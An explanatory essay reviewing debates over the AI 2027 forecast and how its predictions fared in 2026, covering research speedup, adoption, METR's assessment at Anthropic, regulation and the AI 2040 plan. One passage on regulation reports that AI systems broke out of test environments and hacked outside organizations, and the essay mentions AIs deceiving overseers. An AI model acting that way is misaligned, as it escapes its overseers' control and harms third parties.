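titotal's larger complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of "shoddy toy models". Lifland replied that nobody can avoid guessing. A student deciding whether to spend three years at law school is betting on what lawyers will be doing afterwards, whether or not she puts a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply from a third party, praised titotal's technical work but found him much more confident about this philosophical point than about the timelines. Both sides recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. They disagreed about whether a flawed number helps people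 make such plans or lulls them into false confidence.

### Whether better coders would speed up research

*Inference* magazine's review of *AI 2027* predicted very capable coding agents soon, but said superhuman ones might not arrive until 2035. It also disputed what these agents would achieve, which matters because the scenario depends on superhuman coders making research much faster.

According to the review, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coder in March 2027 and has the equivalent of five million H100 AI chips for experiments, or 25 per copy. Results from small experiments often fail to hold in larger models, so a company may test an idea at ten or more sizes before trusting it. If researchers are already waiting for chips, faster programming mostly adds to the wait. The review's estimate of the likely speedup was between 20% and threefold, compared with the roughly fivefold speedup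 it attributed to the forecast.

Mowshowitz reported a similar dispute between the research group Epoch AI and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Epoch argued that major advances such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had depended on large amounts of computing power. Greenblatt replied that researchers had first confirmed those advances at small scale. Both claims can be true of the same invention, so the important question is how well an AI could guess from small tests which ideas will work at large scale. AI 2027 relies on this skill, "research taste", after March 2027.

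The review's criticism of the revenue forecast is harder to answer. AI 2027 puts the leading company's annualized revenue at about $120 billion by the second quarter of 2027, while OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. With less revenue, the company would buy fewer chips, which would slow its research.

### How quickly people would use it

Douthat had argued that land, customers and regulators would hold AI back. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025. In their view, AI changes the world when people use it, so faster progress in the laboratory does not necessarily speed up those changes.

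"AI as Normal Technology" cited about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be careful, because one tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Even chatbots, which 40% of American adults had used by August 2024, were used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

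The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), objected that these examples came from the most cautious institutions. Doctors were already using AI without waiting for their hospitals to approve a sepsis tool, and in one study 76% of them had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

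Those percentages count anyone who uses AI, including a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan but still makes the decision. The Project argued more convincingly that its scenario depends on early use by only the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and already use their own models. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

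Narayanan and Kapoor also expected real-world conditions to limit how fast AI could learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. The Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data today's AI needs, which might change. But a teenager already has many years of experience with the physical world, and a car company has to prove that its system is safe in millions of cars, so the comparison explains only part of the delay.

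They disagreed most deeply over whether AI could far surpass people outside simple games such as chess. If it couldn't, a company with the best AI would still need the rest of society's cooperation. But an AI far more capable than people might find ways around the obstacles for the company, and slow adoption by hospitals would then be a poor guide to AI's impact.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal at all. They also agreed that it might not arrive that decade, that nobody had solved alignment, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The statement resolved much of the apparent conflict over policy, but the two sides' forecasts still differed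 as much as before.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, and took the automation of AI research seriously. But they still expected people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects.

### Whether other AIs could protect people

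Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* in July 2025. He thought the scenario gave one AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged. Buterin argued that if the scenario's world could cure most diseases by 2029, it could also fill its buildings with air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and sensors that detect new viruses. People could use their own AIs to find holes in their software and warn them of manipulation. A biological attack that killed nearly everyone would then be much harder to carry out. He still favored slowing AI down, but he was wary of plans that relied on giving one company or country an unbeatable lead.

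AI 2027 partly answers this. By 2030, no strong, independent AI exists to organize the defense, because both countries have handed control to Consensus-1. OpenBrain's other rivals began only months behind, but that is a huge gap when research runs at 50 times its normal speed.

Buterin's defense needs several AI developers to stay close together, and at least one of them to have an AI that is truly on people's side. It also needs time, because somebody has to install the lamps, while a pathogen spreads by itself. Douthat expected industrial delays, which would hamper this kind of defense as well as a robot army. Still, Buterin identified a real gap in AI 2027, which describes the attacker's progress in detail but has much less about what millions of frightened people with excellent tools would do.

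### Who benefits from the story

SE Gyges also argued that AI 2027 reads like a pitch to OpenAI's investors. OpenBrain resembles OpenAI, and in the slowdown ending it absorbs its main American rivals. That supposedly safe path is only a little slower than the one that kills everybody. Chinese AI is always misaligned in the scenario, and only American AI has a chance of being safe, so protecting humanity means helping the leading American company.

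Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he didn't trust it, and he and his co-authors say plainly that they hope none of the scenario happens. SE Gyges answered that a person can quit a company over one disagreement and keep most of its assumptions, including its faith in test scores and computing power. That is true, but it only describes what former employees tend to believe and doesn't show that any particular assumption is wrong. SE Gyges also misread one of the forecast's central figures, taking OpenBrain's 50% faster progress as a lead over its competitors, when AI 2027 was comparing OpenBrain's progress with what it would be without AI help.

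The charge is more convincing as a description of how people might use the story. An investor could ignore both endings and remember that the first company to automate research wins everything, which is a good reason to buy shares. The authors can't prevent that reading, whatever they intended, though SE Gyges offered no evidence that any investor had read the story that way.

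## How the forecast and the objections fared in 2026

AI 2027 places its takeoff, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, in 2027. By December 2026, only the scenario's opening could therefore be checked against events.

### The authors' scorecard

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they combined results by category to keep that subject from dominating. This gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarized as roughly 65%. A plain average of the 15 would have been higher, at 75%.

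The start and end of 2027 are 21 and 33 months after the beginning of April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become 21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July, newer data raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which would put the takeoff between August 2027 and late 2028 without the adjustment for slower growth.

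The results behind the average varied widely. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph the team had shared. The team also judged that AI's speedup of research was behind the forecast, largely because they now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

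Revenue grew faster than forecast. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 *Inference* had called the revenue forecast too high, which has so far proved wrong. The race was also closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain led by three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the leading American company zero to two months ahead of its rivals, so a company that slowed down by itself would be caught sooner.

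Todd ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, ahead of those by most superforecasters and AI researchers. But he relied on the team's own August figure of 70–90% for the scenario's overall pace.

### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Kokotajlo's predicted dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. They are for three different milestones, and dates are comparable only when they are for the same one. An Automated Coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

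| Milestone | Published | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Before April 2026 | Median late 2029 |
| AC | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| AC | August 2026 | Median November 2027 |
| SAR | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| SAR | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the team) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to new measurements. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgment, and dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the new rate.

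By August the team had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extrapolated the gain, which is the speedup minus one. Kokotajlo's figures were a current speedup of twofold, a gain that doubles every five months, and a twentyfold speedup for an Automated Coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

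The twofold starting point was a compromise between the speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times that METR had measured and the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff had reported. METR thought its own figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study.

### METR inside Anthropic

The large change in November came from a single report by METR staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures.

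The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who left out unreleased models could see one sudden jump and no change in the trend.

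METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that publishing this material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but readers would need the details of bottlenecks to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

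According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days later, Anthropic declared it met in an amended securities filing, based on what the company expected from future models.

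Kokotajlo's team took the METR findings to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The added 0.7 is roughly 80% of the extra 0.9. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared that speedup with the one in AI 2027 and concluded that reality was five months ahead. The scorecard can still show slower progress overall, because it also counts measures such as company valuations and test scores.

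The size of the lead depends on how one converts the scenario's numbers. AI 2027 gives Agent-2 a research multiplier of 3 in January 2027. Averaging that with ordinary growth in computing power, as the scenario does elsewhere, gives an overall speed of (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is more than 1.7. On this rougher comparison, progress in November 2026 was at most about two months ahead of the scenario.

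Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when SAR would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also used their full model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and got a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 pushed the dates later.

Before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team could not establish why the model had been so wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the speedup would be a sensible way to update a sound model, but it doesn't correct whatever made this one wrong. The simpler methods support the team's new view better. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

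### The case against 2027

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that acceleration at Anthropic is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence later usually think the difficulty comes after SAR, when AI needs data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings don't cover that step.

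Tadepalli also thought METR had credited AI with too much. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute, the chips on which researchers test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, he argued, a sensible company gives them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

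Doubling compute multiplies software progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Without extra compute, researchers would have to become 76% more productive for the same gain. After Tadepalli accounted for a likely increase in chips, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. If AI contributed half of the extra 0.9, it would speed up progress by 1.45 times instead of 1.7.

He had no figures for how Anthropic's experimental compute had grown, so this too is an estimate. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused part of their effect. But chips cost money and take time to install, so this part of the acceleration would be harder to repeat than software improvements.

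His third objection concerned employees' self-reports. In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, some Anthropic staff reported speedups of up to twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show how AI could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, which he found unbelievable. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier models, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But that survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

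Six weeks before METR's report came out, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam disputed the idea of a self-sustaining loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified case, if a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 2% improvement, that to 0.4%, and so on, the gains shrink toward zero and total 12.5%. The loop would have to be five times stronger for each improvement to produce another as large.

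Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that point but don't refute his main argument, since progress can double in speed even with a weak feedback loop if companies keep adding chips. Naam wanted better data and acknowledged that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

On 27 November Patel published a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. They disagreed mostly over whether AI could keep improving itself through many rounds of better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil saw too little evidence that it could. Kokotajlo expected automated researchers to get around present limits, including how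 much data AI needs to learn.

Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but he agreed that a serious plan was needed even at his odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a middle position on the narrower question of SAR, putting the chance that it arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that plans should work whether or not it comes that soon.

### What AI can do and what people do with it

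Douthat had expected AI's effects to lag behind its abilities. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

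Output has risen much less than ability. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently only one of the constraints on releases. The same may be true of AI research, as *Inference* had argued.

American employment has changed even less. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than a million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that data-center construction employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest.

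This doesn't contradict the scenario, which also has most people still working at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo's predictions of mass unemployment are for later years. Like most forecasters, Todd had expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is real progress since Douthat's refrigerator video, but it is only a proof of concept, far from the million robots a month in the scenario's race ending.

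The evidence from 2026 favors Douthat's general view that the use of AI lags behind its abilities. It doesn't directly test his estimate of five to ten years between a finished robot design and mass production, or Kokotajlo's shorter estimate, because the AI that both men imagined designing the robots doesn't exist yet.

### Did regulation wait for a disaster?

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws without a catastrophe forcing them to, although Douthat expected governments to wait. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have similar laws taking effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

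These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, however, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, after the year in which Kokotajlo's team expects SAR.

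In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, so voters are not the obstacle to slowing it down. Smaller incidents may also have more influence than Kokotajlo expected in 2025. In July 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations, as Kevin Frazier recounted on Lawfare's podcast. Kokotajlo told him that about 1,000 AI company employees had since signed a petition for governments to be able to slow development, and that both companies had more or less endorsed it. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging.

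The companies have begun to propose limits themselves. The Next Web reported that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and take each further step only with adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring AI ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but replied, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

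So far these are only proposals, and competition continues. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Douthat was wrong that regulation must wait for a disaster, but nobody has yet shown that a government will restrain the leading companies without one.

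### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is another year-by-year scenario, but it describes what the team wants governments to do. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize the plan alongside a long interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

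The first of the plan's four principles is to buy time by letting AI research continue only at an ordinary pace. The second is that companies publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, while customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely so that no small group controls the only powerful systems.

The fourth principle is to keep the arrangement reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed after several years, a new race would be much faster than the one it had prevented. The countries would therefore agree that if the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centers built since it was made. This may be the hardest promise to believe, because each country would have to destroy its most valuable machines just when it had stopped trusting the other.

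Checking compliance looks easier. The paper estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare to each other, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. It also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared projects.

Daily life would still change very quickly. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at TED-AI, the economy roughly doubles each year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work. A "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. Kokotajlo expects people to be comfortable but makes no confident prediction about how society would cope.

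The plan also shows how extra years could help, which Kokotajlo had doubted in 2025. Outsiders would be able to see the research, so more people could notice if AIs were deceiving those in charge. Trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability would also have time to work on controlling stronger ones.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted that little of importance happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, since a working domestic system would make the deal easier to reach. JD Vance implied the opposite order when he worried about pausing while China did not.

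The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if adopted, it would carry roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, those figures give a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.
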